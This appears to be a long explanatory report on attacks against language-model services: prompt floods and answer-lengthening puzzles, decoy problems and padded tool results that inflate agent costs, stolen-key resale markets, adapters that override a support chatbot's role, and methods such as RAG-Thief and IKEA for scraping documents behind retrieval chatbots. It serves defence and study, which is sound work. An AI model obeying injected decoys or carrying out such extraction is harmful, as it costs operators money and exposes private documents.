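# Model extraction and scraping attacks on language-model APIs, and bot detection at the network edge

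## How a language-model service answers a request and what it exposes

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and continues it. The strongest models run on racks of specialised processors (GPUs), and most businesses that use one rent access to it. Their software sends prompts over the internet to an inference API, an interface that runs the model on each prompt and returns the answer. The provider bills them by the amount of text. Many of these businesses put a chatbot on a public website, where any visitor can run the model at the business's expense.

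Automated clients abuse this access in three ways. They use up computing power that somebody else pays for, question a chatbot until they have recovered the documents it draws on, or collect answers in bulk and train a copy of the model on them. Each attack can consist entirely of well-formed requests that look ordinary individually. To stop these attacks, an operator has to choose the stage at which to refuse a request, and the later it refuses, the more money it has already spent on processing.

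### The path of a request

When a customer types a question into a shop's support chatbot, the browser sends it to the shop's address in an HTTP request, the standard message of the web. On many large sites, that address leads first to the edge, a set of servers that a company such as Akamai or Cloudflare operates between the client and the shop's own machines. An edge server receives the request's network address and technical details of the connection and the software that opened it, and can compare these with other traffic crossing the same network. The network address is weak evidence of where a request came from, because the sender may use a proxy, a relay that forwards traffic under its own address. A residential proxy forwards traffic through home internet connections, so a machine in a data centre can appear to be in a household.

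Vercel, a web-hosting company, charges about $2 per million HTTP requests, so refusing a request at this point costs almost nothing. Edge networks now examine the text of prompts as well. Akamai's *Firewall for AI* looks for attempts to manipulate the model. Akamai says it also detects scraping and attempts to extract the model, but gives no detection rates. Cloudflare runs prompts through Llama Guard, a model that sorts text into categories such as hate or criminal planning, and can block a prompt before it reaches the operator's infrastructure. Llama Guard is itself a language model and takes some computing power to run, so it makes sense to check the address and client software first, since those tests need less.

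Any check for attacks will miss some and flag some legitimate requests. Its true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests it flags. When attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate can mean that a filter blocks more legitimate requests than attacks. If 1,000 requests in a million are hostile, a filter with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% blocks 990 attacks and 9,990 legitimate requests.

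After the edge, a request reaches a gateway, which identifies the caller by verifying a credential, looks up the account's quota and passes the request to a model. Akamai sells such a gateway, for identity checks and cost control, as a companion to its firewall. In a small service the gateway may be a few lines of the application's own code, and Vercel places its bot check there, just before the call to the model. Refusing a request at the gateway uses some network traffic and a database lookup, but no GPU time.

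The shop's application then assembles the full prompt by adding standing instructions to the customer's question. If the chatbot draws on company documents, the application also searches a document store for relevant passages and pastes them into the prompt so that the model can answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The customer's ten-word question may become a prompt of several thousand words.

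The request then enters the inference server, where it waits in a queue until the model reads the prompt and generates the answer. The operator can still drop a queued request at this point, which uses little compute. For this reason, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, recommends limits on queued work. It also recommends timeouts for requests that run too long, though a timeout saves only the compute for the part of the answer not yet generated. The finished answer returns through the same layers, where a filter can withhold it, for instance because it contains confidential data, but the operator has already paid to generate it.

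Some servers have none of these layers in front of them. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated carelessly configured copies of LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama, three common programs for running models or relaying requests to them. The first malicious request came within five hours, and in four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Only about 6% of the addresses ever requested generated text. Roughly three quarters of all requests were just queries about which models and versions the server offered. Lenhard's company sells fraud detection, and traffic to an unguarded server is a poor guide to traffic at a commercial API. Still, most of this probing came before any use of a GPU, when refusing a request takes the least computation.

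### Tokens and the cost of an answer

Models process text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes two phases of processing after a request leaves the queue. In the first, prefill, the server processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, feeding each back into the model to obtain the next, until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

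The two phases strain different parts of the hardware. The GPU's arithmetic speed limits prefill, and one long prompt can saturate a GPU, according to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026). Decode does little arithmetic per token, but every step has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with stored intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. The store of these results, called the key-value cache, spares the server from reprocessing the whole text for each new token.

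It also makes long requests expensive to host. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the memory a request occupies at any instant is proportional to its tokens, while the total amount of reading from that memory grows faster. The reason is simple to work out. With a prompt of P tokens and an answer of D tokens, a model that consults every earlier token at each step reads roughly

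PD + D²/2

cache entries in the course of the answer. For a prompt and an answer of 1,000 tokens each, that is 1.5 million entries. Doubling the answer to 2,000 tokens raises the figure to 4 million. Meanwhile the memory that this request holds is unavailable to everyone else's.

In ordinary traffic, prompts are usually much longer than answers. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) analyses 6.12 billion requests that one production service handled between April 2025 and April 2026, and its totals work out to an average of about 5,850 prompt tokens and 410 answer tokens per request. A long prompt is therefore not in itself a sign of abuse. It can also be inexpensive to serve if the server has processed it before and still holds its cache, because the server can then skip prefill. *Tutti* (2026) reports that this lowers the cost per token by up to about 90%. A thousand copies of one question can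 therefore be much cheaper to serve than a thousand different questions of the same length.

No checkpoint on the path can determine in advance how much computation a request will take. The gateway can count the tokens in the prompt when the request arrives, but the length of the answer is still unknown. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) treats this uncertainty as part of the basic scheduling problem. The operator can only set a maximum length. Reasoning models add to the uncertainty because they write out long intermediate working before they answer, so a one-line puzzle may produce thousands of tokens. Agents, programs in which a model works through a task by repeatedly calling tools and itself, add still more. Microsoft notes that a single run can take hundreds of model calls, none of which looks wrong on its own.

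Answering a request to a language model costs far more than sending one. Vercel, which sells protection against attacks that exploit this gap, puts the ratio at a million to one, comparing its price of $2 per million HTTP requests with a single agent prompt that costs $2 on a frontier model. That ratio is the top of the range. Vercel's figures for an April 2026 attack on its documentation chatbot, which ran on a small model, imply a cost of about half a cent per request. That is still more than 2,500 times the price of the HTTP request, so a service can easily afford to check every request.

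### Chat boxes and developer APIs

Two services that run the same model at the same cost can still need different defences because their normal clients differ. People normally use a chat box on a public website through a browser, which runs scripts, stores cookies and registers mouse movements. The operator can therefore send a script with the page that attaches evidence to each request. Vercel's bot check works this way, and fails if the page has not been set up to supply the evidence. An edge network can use such signals to compute a bot score, an estimate of how likely a request is to come from an automated client. On a page built for people, a high score is a good reason to intervene.

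The normal client of a developer API is a program, such as a customer's server, a coding tool or a job that summarises documents overnight. A rule against automation would therefore block every paying customer, and there is no web page in which to run a detection script or observe mouse movements. It is more useful to check whose program is calling and whether its behaviour fits the account. Callers are easier to identify on an API than in a chat box, which often serves anonymous visitors, because they normally hold a key tied to an account with a payment method. However, the key does not reliably identify the caller if it has been stolen.

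The caller of a developer API also has more control, typically choosing the model and writing the whole prompt, whereas a support chatbot adds the operator's instructions to every question. Vercel therefore ranks public playgrounds, where visitors can freely try out models, as the most exposed kind of endpoint (an address at which a service accepts requests), and support bots with fixed instructions as less exposed.

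A chat page sends its requests to an endpoint that a program can also call directly, and attackers build adapters that let other software use a website's chatbot as though it were a standard developer API. DataDome, which sells bot detection, says that protecting a website is not enough by itself, because many applications reach their models through an API.

### Computing power, documents and behaviour

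An attacker who targets a service's computing power may want to exhaust it or use it. Someone who floods the service to take it offline or run up its bill doesn't need the answers. In inference theft, the attacker uses, and often resells, model calls that someone else pays for, so the answers must be good enough to sell.

Retrieval exposes documents by adding their text to the model's input. Knowledge-base scraping is the recovery of those documents by systematic questioning. The input also contains other text that the visitor does not see. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, lists developer instructions, user roles, permission models and descriptions of the tools that the model can call. Meiri's team at Akamai studied more than 170 assistants and observed that an assistant may resist a direct request for sensitive information but still reveal which tools and knowledge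 sources it has. The 2026 OWASP text, as quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), advises practitioners to assume "that hidden context is discoverable".

The third target is the model's behaviour. Model extraction uses an API's answers to recover a model's parameters or, more loosely, to reproduce what the model does. Attackers usually reproduce a model's behaviour by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is routine and legitimate when the owner of the first model permits it. The copy an attacker trains is called a surrogate.

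Training-data extraction is a different attack, despite the similar name. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks* lists the prompt, the training set and the connected APIs as separate sources of data that a model may leak. A model's parameters can retain text from the training set, and an attacker may be able to extract it even when no document store is attached. Deleting a file from a chatbot's document store, and from any copies and logs the chatbot can search, stops the chatbot from retrieving it, but deleting the file from the training set does not change a model that has already been trained on it.

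How late a defence can still work depends on what the attacker needs from the response. A flood of requests has done its damage once the model has run. Scrapers and model copiers gain nothing until they receive the answers, so an operator can still hinder them after the model has run by withholding an answer or reducing its detail. F5's *How Bots Attack Large Language Models* (2025) argues that automation is the common factor, because attackers nearly always rely on bots to reach the necessary scale. F5 sells bot protection and offers reasoning rather than measurements, but the reasoning is sound for these three attacks, because a few prompts will not drain a budget, and copying a model or a large document collection takes many questions.

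### "Unbounded consumption" and "prompt storms"

The closest thing to an official name for these problems is "unbounded consumption", a category in the 2025 edition of a list from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation. It broadens an earlier category, "Model Denial of Service", which OWASP's *LLM04* described as an attacker consuming an exceptional amount of resources. An application has the broader weakness if it lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", and the consequences can range from an outage to theft of the model. The 2025 entry includes "denial of wallet", in which an attacker exploits pay-per-use pricing to leave the owner with an unsustainable bill.

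OWASP (2026) moved the category from tenth place to sixth in its new edition, released in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes the rise to the resources and money defenders must spend on the problem. Invicti, a security vendor, links it to a shift in emphasis from outages to the gap between what a request costs the attacker and what it costs the victim. Invicti reports that practitioners' votes determine three quarters of the ranking and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents determines the rest, so sixth place reflects professional concern more than frequency. OWASP also now considers limits on the number of requests insufficient and calls for controls based on tokens and spending, which follows from how unequal two requests can be.

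The unbounded consumption category covers two of the three targets, computing power and the model itself, because attacks on both depend on being able to keep sending requests. Leaked documents fall mainly under two other entries, "sensitive information disclosure" and "hidden context exposure", so an operator who addresses only unbounded consumption can leave documents unprotected.

"Prompt storm" has no settled meaning. TrustAtlas' *LLM10*, a guide for buyers of AI products, mentions "prompt-storm DoS" (denial of service) without defining it, while the Chrome Web Store's *PromptStorm* is a browser extension that supplies ready-made prompts. Other security firms use different terms for much the same event. PurpleSec calls it "prompt flooding" in *DoS Via Prompt Flooding*, and Palo Alto Networks classes a sudden spike in requests to a model under "Denial of ML Service" and "Cost Harvesting",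 two entries in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. "Prompt storm" is still a useful label for a sudden flood of automated prompts that consumes a service's computing power or budget, whether the sender wants to disrupt the service or use it at the operator's expense.

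## Floods of prompts and stolen inference

The sender of a prompt storm may want to slow a service down or take it offline (denial of service), run up its owner's bill (denial of wallet), or obtain answers to use or sell (inference theft). The traffic can look much the same in all three cases, but a reseller, unlike an attacker who wants an outage, needs the service to stay up and does best if nobody notices.

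Denial of wallet is older than language models. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) credits earlier researchers with defining it for serverless computing, where a cloud company charges its customer for each run of a program. An outsider who can trigger runs cheaply can exhaust the customer's money. If the customer has set a spending cap, the attack can cause an outage by using up the budget; otherwise the program keeps running and the charges mount.

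The attacker also has to make someone else pay. A customer who sends expensive prompts to a developer API normally pays for every token, so the provider loses little. Free trials, public chatbots and stolen keys shift the cost to another party, as do flat-rate subscriptions, where the provider absorbs the cost of long answers. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who opens several subscriptions and uses them to send the most expensive prompts available.

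### Prompts that force long answers

An attacker needs few requests if each one takes a lot of computation. *ThinkTrap* (2025) points out that computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. Reasoning models are therefore especially exposed, because they produce long intermediate working.

Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short puzzles that make other models produce as much of this working as possible. They tried the puzzles on ten models, including three commercial ones from late 2025. Puzzles in the most effective set averaged 181 tokens and drew responses averaging 18,759 tokens, about 16 times the 1,158 for simple factual questions. Response length varied widely between models, with GPT-5 averaging 6,783 tokens and MiniMax-M2 averaging 30,924.

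It is easy to work out what this does to a server. If a fraction q of requests are attack prompts, and each costs r times as much as an ordinary request, the attack takes up

qr / (qr + 1 − q)

of the computing time. With r = 16 and q = 10%, that comes to 64%. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that answered one request at a time and cut answers off at about 32,000 tokens, and their result for 10% attack traffic was 64.3%. The server's output of ordinary answers fell by half, from 8.5 a minute to 4.3. At 5% attack traffic the share was 48.3%, and at 1% it was 20.7%. The formula gives only 14% for the last case, but 1% of the simulation's 100 requests is a single prompt, so that figure depends heavily on which prompt it was.

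The ordinary traffic in this simulation consisted of simple questions, which makes the attack look stronger than it would on a service whose users ask harder ones. Trick questions from the SimpleBench benchmark drew 4,268 tokens on average. If normal users asked such questions, r would be about 4.4, and 10% attack traffic would take about a third of the computing time. Problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, drew 11,926 tokens, nearly two thirds as many as the attack puzzles.

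Legitimate questions can require almost as much computation as attack prompts, so a filter has difficulty telling them apart by their wording. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that combined a check for unnatural text with a second language model's judgement. It caught every prompt from two older attack methods, one using gibberish and the other very long prompts, but only 0.2% of the new puzzles. Lowering the limit on answer length from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens worked better, reducing the attack's share of computing time from 64.3% to 27.4%, but a limit that low also cuts off long answers that customers want.

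### When long answers slow other users

In that simulation, each long answer held up every request behind it. Modern serving software avoids this with continuous batching, in which the GPU generates tokens for many requests in parallel and starts the next request in the queue when one finishes. A long answer then occupies one slot while short requests use the others.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, measured how attack prompts that force long answers affect other users of a small model running on one GPU, with room for 16 requests at a time. When these prompts made up between half and three quarters of the traffic, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token of their answers. Later tokens arrived about 7% more slowly, because all the requests share the same connection to memory.

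This protection lasts only while the GPU has free memory, and during that time forced long answers mainly cost money. Long answers fill the key-value cache, and once it is full the server must delay new requests, or interrupt running ones and later repeat or reload their work. Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker who keeps a server in this state can make other users wait up to 742 times as long for a first token. Operators who want early warning of an outage should therefore monitor memory use and queue length as well as the number of requests.

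Less is known about what an attack costs the attacker. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey that distinguishes single inputs requiring heavy computation from floods of requests, criticizes most studies for reporting only the burden on the victim. A fair comparison would include the effort of developing the prompts, the price of sending them and the failed attempts. A customer who pays by the token also pays about 16 times as much for a prompt that draws 16 times as many tokens.

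### Costs that build up inside an agent

Some attackers can raise a victim's bill without sending the model anything. *OverThink* (2025) describes decoy problems hidden in documents that an application reads. The model works through the decoys before it answers, but it still gives the expected answer, so the user has little reason to suspect an attack. The decoys multiplied reasoning tokens by up to 46 on one set of questions and by up to 12.7 in coding agents.

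Agents add a further cost because they usually send the accumulated history of a task back to the model at every step. Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who controls the results of a tool that the agent already uses, such as an outside document service. The tool returns a plausible page padded with extra text, along with a suggestion to fetch another. If the first prompt has P tokens, each result adds T tokens, and the agent makes N model calls, the total input is

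NP + N(N − 1)T/2

With a first prompt of 1,000 tokens and results of 2,000 tokens each, ten calls process a total of 100,000 input tokens, and twenty calls process 400,000. Doubling the number of calls quadruples the total input, and the provider charges for the input on every call.

The researchers ran 243 sessions on six model families. At list prices, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive normal session. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the tool and did not estimate how often that happens. The size of the effect also varies greatly with the setting. Zhang and colleagues collect earlier results in which one attack, in a setup close to real use, multiplied token consumption six- or sevenfold, and another, measured differently, multiplied output by up to 658.

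Deleting old tool results would stop the growth, but agents often need them. In tests with two providers, agents completed 2 of 12 tasks that depended on their history after the software had deleted it. When the software compressed the history instead, they completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. Few developers have built in any such limit. Zhang and colleagues examined 95 randomly chosen public code repositories for connecting tools to agents and found a working safeguard in 17, only one of which limited cost.

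### The attack on Vercel's documentation chatbot

Vercel is one of the few companies to have published figures for an attack on its own chatbot. On 12 April 2026, traffic to its documentation chatbot, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, rose to about ten times its normal volume and peaked at 1,300 requests a minute. Over two days, the attackers sent hundreds of thousands of automated requests through residential proxies, spread across so many network addresses that limits on each address were ineffective.

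Vercel estimates that the attack's peak rate of 1,300 requests a minute would cost more than $10,000 a day. A full day at that rate would bring 1,300 × 60 × 24 = 1.87 million requests, so each one cost roughly half a cent. The actual loss must have been smaller than $10,000, because "hundreds of thousands" of requests would have cost about $1,000 to $5,000 even if every one had reached the model, and Vercel blocked many of them.

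Vercel says that its bot check, BotID, blocked more than 10,000 requests in the first minutes and that traffic was back to normal within 24 hours. It attributes this to checking every request instead of once per session. Vercel sells BotID and does not say how many automated requests got through or how many real visitors the check turned away.

The company presents the incident as inference theft but does not trace where the answers went. Someone who only wanted to run up the bill could have produced the same traffic.

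### Turning a chatbot into a general-purpose API

Stolen answers are worth most when buyers can use them in the software they already have. Coding tools and other programs are generally built for an inference API in OpenAI's or Anthropic's format, but each company's chatbot uses its own format. Resellers therefore use an adapter that rewrites each standard request as a message to the chatbot and converts the reply back. The same adapter can serve any number of customers.

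The adapter also hides the customers, because they log in to the reseller's service. The chatbot's operator never sees their accounts or sessions, only the messages that the adapter relays through proxies. A public example is Chipotlai Max, a modified coding agent whose adapter presents the support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle as an OpenAI-style API. Its developers openly ask for help doing the same with the chatbots of Home Depot, Lowe's, Target and Starbucks.

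Vercel estimates that reselling calls at 5–10% of the list price can still be very profitable, since the reseller pays nothing for the model. At the rate of the April attack, the victim would lose $10,000 a day and the reseller would take in $500 to $1,000. That revenue limits what the reseller can spend on getting past a defence. A thousand calls that cost the victim half a cent each would sell for about 50 cents at most. If defeating a check cost more than that per thousand calls, this chatbot would be unprofitable to resell.

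An endpoint is worth more to resellers when callers have more control over the prompt. A coding agent has to send its own long instructions, source files and list of tools, and it needs the output in an exact format. A public playground can pass all this through almost unchanged. A support chatbot with fixed instructions may answer as a restaurant assistant or refuse to write code, so the adapter has to override that role, which uses extra tokens and may fail. Fixing the model and the instructions on the server therefore makes an endpoint less attractive, but Vercel reports that attackers have learned to get around such instructions cheaply enough to make resale worthwhile.

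### Stolen keys and open servers

Security researchers call the theft of paid model access "LLMjacking". Thieves usually get in with stolen API keys or cloud credentials.

The security firm Sysdig described an early case in May 2024. The thieves had a script that tested credentials against ten AI services, and Sysdig also found signs of a relay for sharing access to the compromised accounts, which suggested resale. It estimated that an undetected attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. By September 2024, Sysdig had raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day for the most expensive models. Thieves had also begun using stolen cloud credentials to switch on models that the account owner had never enabled, so even an organisation that did not use language models could be billed for them.

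Those figures were estimates of what a theft could cost, but later reports describe charges that victims incurred. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), thieves ran up more than $100,000 in a single day on some victims' accounts, and a few victims lost $1 million before anyone cut off the access. At Vercel's figure of $2 for an expensive agent prompt, 50,000 calls would cost $100,000. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for use he had not authorised, and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. These cases came to a security company's attention, so they are weak evidence of the typical loss.

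Thieves also steal from subscriptions, which uses up the victim's allowance instead of running up a bill. *Хакери крадуть токени Claude у передплатників* (Сизов, 2026) retells a TechCrunch story about a British consultant with a $200-a-month Claude plan. His recorded use rose from 45% to 55% of his limit while he wasn't working. Anthropic found that somebody had used a compromised session key to create more credentials, and that an outside service had probably been running other people's requests through his account. Anthropic suspended the account and refunded part of the subscription, but the interruption hurt his business. He could see only his total use, not individual requests, so a slower theft might have gone unnoticed for months.

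Some attackers do not need a key because they use servers that don't require one. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers in December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. In their account, automated scanners search the internet for unprotected model servers, and two to eight hours later other machines test what each server can do and how good its answers are. A marketplace that advertises on Discord and Telegram then sells access to more than 30 model providers. Its targets include customer-support and sales chatbots that have no login or usage limits.

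Only some of the 35,000 sessions belong to this business. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for tool servers, through which an intruder might reach a company's files and databases. Cohen and Fogel, who work for Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, link the probing to the marketplace based on shared infrastructure and timing. Decoys can record the search for open servers but not how much of the marketplace's supply comes from those servers.

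### The market in resold access

Stolen keys and open servers supply only part of a larger trade. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) describes "relays", services that pass customers' requests to American models at a deep discount, mostly for buyers in mainland China. He tracked the prices of 49 relays and found one package that offered $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, about $60. Willison (2026), a software developer who summarised the investigation, writes that relays get access to the models by abusing free trials, sending requests through unprotected support bots, or paying with stolen cards and disputed charges. The software that spreads requests across a relay's pool of keys is open source and has legitimate uses.

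Okta's *Free tokens for sale* examines one seller, Poison Claude, which explains its method on its website. The seller collects cloud accounts that come with promotional credit, such as the $100 that Amazon offers new customers, and routes each buyer's request to one of them, so the cloud company bears the cost. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active, so a seller of this kind can be quite small.

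Some brokers get access without breaking into accounts, by buying unused credits from startups, which often receive large grants from AI and cloud companies. For *Who Are the Token Brokers?*, Lenhard (2026) wrote to several of these brokers, and one said that its account could spend $100,000 a day. That figure is a sales claim, but founders told Lenhard that they received many such offers. Okta presumes that selling the credits violates the terms on which the startups received them.

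| Seller | Where the access comes from | Price as a share of the official price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest relay tracked | Pooled accounts and keys | About 2% | Lenhard |
| Poison Claude | Accounts with promotional cloud credit | 5–15% | Okta |
| Marketplace in Operation Bizarre Bazaar | Unprotected servers and chatbots | 40–60% | Cohen and Fogel |
| Broker's offer to a startup founder | Not stated | 50–60% | Lenhard |

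These are asking prices, and sellers can substitute a cheaper model for the advertised one, which is hard to detect from a few answers. Buyers can also lose access without warning when the provider closes the accounts behind it. Some sellers charge a flat rate. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes Jet Night, an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month that Google believes runs on stolen keys.

Low prices explain only some of the demand. Anthropic and other American companies do not offer their models in China at any price, so buyers there turn to resellers. In one ordinary office building in Beijing, six of about 30 tenants sell Claude and other models to Chinese customers, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) argues that this trade is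 illegal and that the US government already has the means to pursue it. But action against resellers would not remove the demand for access, and a reseller who loses one source of accounts can turn to another.

Buyers also give up their privacy. A relay has to read each prompt to forward it, so its operator can keep or sell the source code, business documents and personal details that customers send. The operator can also sell the answers to other developers, who can use them for distillation. A reseller can thus earn money twice from the same stolen call, which helps explain how some of them charge so little.

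## Scraping the documents behind a chatbot

Unlike a reseller, who can sell any answer a model gives, a scraper wants answers that draw on documents the operator has not published, such as support records, licensed medical texts or internal manuals. These collections can be expensive to assemble. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of $5.1 million for DBpedia, a public database of facts from Wikipedia, and $120 million for Cyc, an older collection of general knowledge. Someone who recovers enough of a collection can connect it to any language model and offer a rival service.

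### How retrieved passages reach an answer

To set up retrieval, the operator cuts its documents into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The application also computes an embedding for each incoming question. It then finds the k passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and adds them to the prompt. Researchers have mostly tested values of k between 2 and 20.

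Unless the operator adds instructions about them, the model receives these passages as ordinary text and may repeat them. An answer can therefore leak private material even when nobody is attacking. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that is asked about the common side effects of radiation therapy and answers with details of a particular patient, because the system retrieved a confidential record.

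A scraper causes such leaks deliberately and in bulk. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compare six attacks and four defences under the same conditions. Their test collections contain doctor–patient conversations, emails from the energy company Enron, Harry Potter text and a Pokémon encyclopedia. They divide an attacker's query into information, which determines what the application retrieves, and a command to reproduce it. A passage leaks only if the application retrieves it and the model then reproduces it, so if an attack retrieves half of a collection and the model reproduces half of that, the attacker gets a quarter.

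### Asking for the text outright

In the simplest attack, the attacker mentions a subject and tells the model to repeat the retrieved passages word for word. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that models trained to follow instructions readily comply. *The Good and The Bad* (2024), an early study of the problem, also extracted a considerable amount of sensitive text. It found, too, that retrieval made models much less likely to output text memorised from their training data.

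A more capable model can make this attack easier. In the 2026 benchmark, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced more of the retrieved text than two small open models did. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the GPT models' better instruction-following. All four models date from 2024, so the benchmark does not measure how much the safety training of newer models offsets this effect.

An attacker who does not know what a collection contains also has trouble finding its passages. In *RAG-Thief*, Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried general questions with a command attached on collections of 100 passages, with three passages retrieved per query (k = 3). After 200 queries, they had recovered 8% to 19% of the passages.

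### Choosing the next question from the last answer

Jiang and colleagues' own attack does better by using the passages it has already recovered. A small language model generates text that might come before or after each stolen passage. This text becomes the next query because it probably resembles the neighbouring passages. Under the same conditions, the attack recovered 51–73% of the passages nearly word for word. It worked best on Harry Potter, where each passage continues the last, and less well on emails and medical conversations, where one message or conversation has little connection to the next.

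*Pirates of the RAG* (Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps a list of topics, each with a score. The attack adds topics from new passages and lowers a topic's score when it leads to passages the attacker already has. It stops when every score reaches zero. It needs only open-source software and a home computer.

Another attack from 2024, DGEA, sends nonsensical strings of tokens whose embeddings lie far from those of everything recovered so far. In Qi and colleagues' benchmark, 61% of the passages that DGEA retrieved were new, compared with 27% for CopyBreak, an attack by the RAG-Thief team. However, DGEA's advantage depends on the attacker using the same embedding model as the victim, and its results fell sharply when the models differed. *ALDEN* (2026), a newer method that estimates how the hidden documents are distributed, needs a separate run on a dedicated GPU to produce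 each query, and its designers did not test it against defences.

Most of these attacks still end with a command to copy text, which makes them easy to recognise. Wang and colleagues tested three such attacks and their own, IKEA, which has no such command. Each attack sent 256 queries to a chatbot with a medical collection. The question filters checked for hostile intent and suspicious keywords, and added an instruction not to leak. The answer filter withheld text that overlapped too closely with the retrieved passages.

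| Attack | Successful queries, no defence | With filters on the question | With a filter on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Thief | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| DGEA | 90% | 0% | 5% |
| Pirates of the RAG | 99% | 0% | 26% |
| IKEA | 92% | 92% | 91% |

The rise for RAG-Thief in the last column is probably variation between runs.

### Rebuilding content from ordinary questions

IKEA, short for Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack, sends the chatbot questions a customer might ask. It starts from the chatbot's general subject, which is usually public, and generates related concepts and a natural question about each. It avoids concepts similar to those the chatbot could not answer questions about. After an informative answer, it moves to a concept related to that answer but as far as possible from the previous question.

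The attacker receives paraphrases, so little of the original wording comes through. On the medical collection, the overlap between IKEA's results and the original text scored 0.28 out of 1, compared with 0.96 for DGEA. Paraphrases still give the attacker the facts, but they are almost useless for republishing a novel. Answers also mix retrieved facts with the model's general knowledge, and the attacker has to separate them. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* describes a method that compares the chatbot's answers with those of an ordinary model. The method identified the private content with over 90% accuracy when the collection covered a single field.

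Wang and colleagues report that IKEA achieved an "extraction efficiency" of 58–87% across five collections. This is the number of distinct documents extracted divided by the number of queries times k, not the share of the collection recovered. Even if each of the 256 questions had brought up 16 new records, the attack would have reached less than 4% of the 112,000 records in the medical collection. In the independent benchmark, only 25% of the passages that IKEA retrieved were new.

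The copy was also imperfect. A substitute chatbot built from the stolen answers to 512 questions about Pokémon got 43% of multiple-choice questions right. The original system, with the same input filters, scored 92% in a different test about Pokémon.

*Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves on IKEA by planning across the whole attack. Its program, RAGCrawler, maps the things mentioned in each answer and how they are related, then looks for gaps. If the answers from a support archive have included fixes for two software faults but not for a third, the next question is about the missing fix. With 1,000 documents, k = 10 and 1,000 questions, RAGCrawler's questions retrieved an average of 67% of the documents, compared with 46% for IKEA and 10% for RAG-Thief. RAG-Thief got nothing from GPT-4o mini, whose safety training made it reject the copying commands.

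These percentages count documents that entered the prompt, and an answer may not reveal everything in them. Substitute chatbots built from RAGCrawler's results could answer only 38–53% of test questions. But the attack is cheap, since running the attacker's own language model cost 33 to 53 cents per collection.

An intent detector flagged 1.07% of RAGCrawler's questions. Detectors that judge each question separately may not be able to catch many more, because only the whole series distinguishes a scraper from a curious customer. Even the series can be hard to recognise. A detector that examined sequences of questions caught 3% of IKEA's at a false positive rate of 1%.

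Some operators rewrite questions before retrieval to clarify them and remove hostile instructions. This can help attackers extract more documents. On one model, it raised average coverage from 69% to 74% for RAGCrawler and from 15% to 58% for RAG-Thief. Rewriting removed the conspicuous commands from RAG-Thief's queries and left clear questions that retrieved more documents.

### How many questions it takes

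A simple model gives a first estimate of how long scraping takes. Suppose a collection has N passages and each query retrieves k of them at random. One query misses a given passage with probability 1 − k/N, and q independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − k/N)^q, which is close to exp(−qk/N) when k is much smaller than N. The attacker can therefore expect to have seen a share of about

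1 − exp(−qk/N)

To retrieve a share c of a collection of N passages, with k passages returned per query, the attacker needs about (N/k) × ln(1/(1 − c)) queries. With N = 10,000 and k = 5, the attacker needs about 1,400 queries for half the collection, 4,600 for 90% and 9,200 for 99%. The last tenth takes many queries because most retrieved passages are by then repeats. An attacker who never received the same passage twice would need only 1,800 queries for 90%.

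Yao and colleagues compared three attacks on 1,000 documents with k = 10. For that setup, this formula predicts that 230 queries would retrieve 90% of the documents. RAGCrawler, the best of the three attacks, needed far more.

| Collection | Queries for 50% | Queries for 70% | Queries for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random retrieval (formula) | 69 | 120 | 230 |
| Consumer health articles | 200 | 595 | 1,753 |
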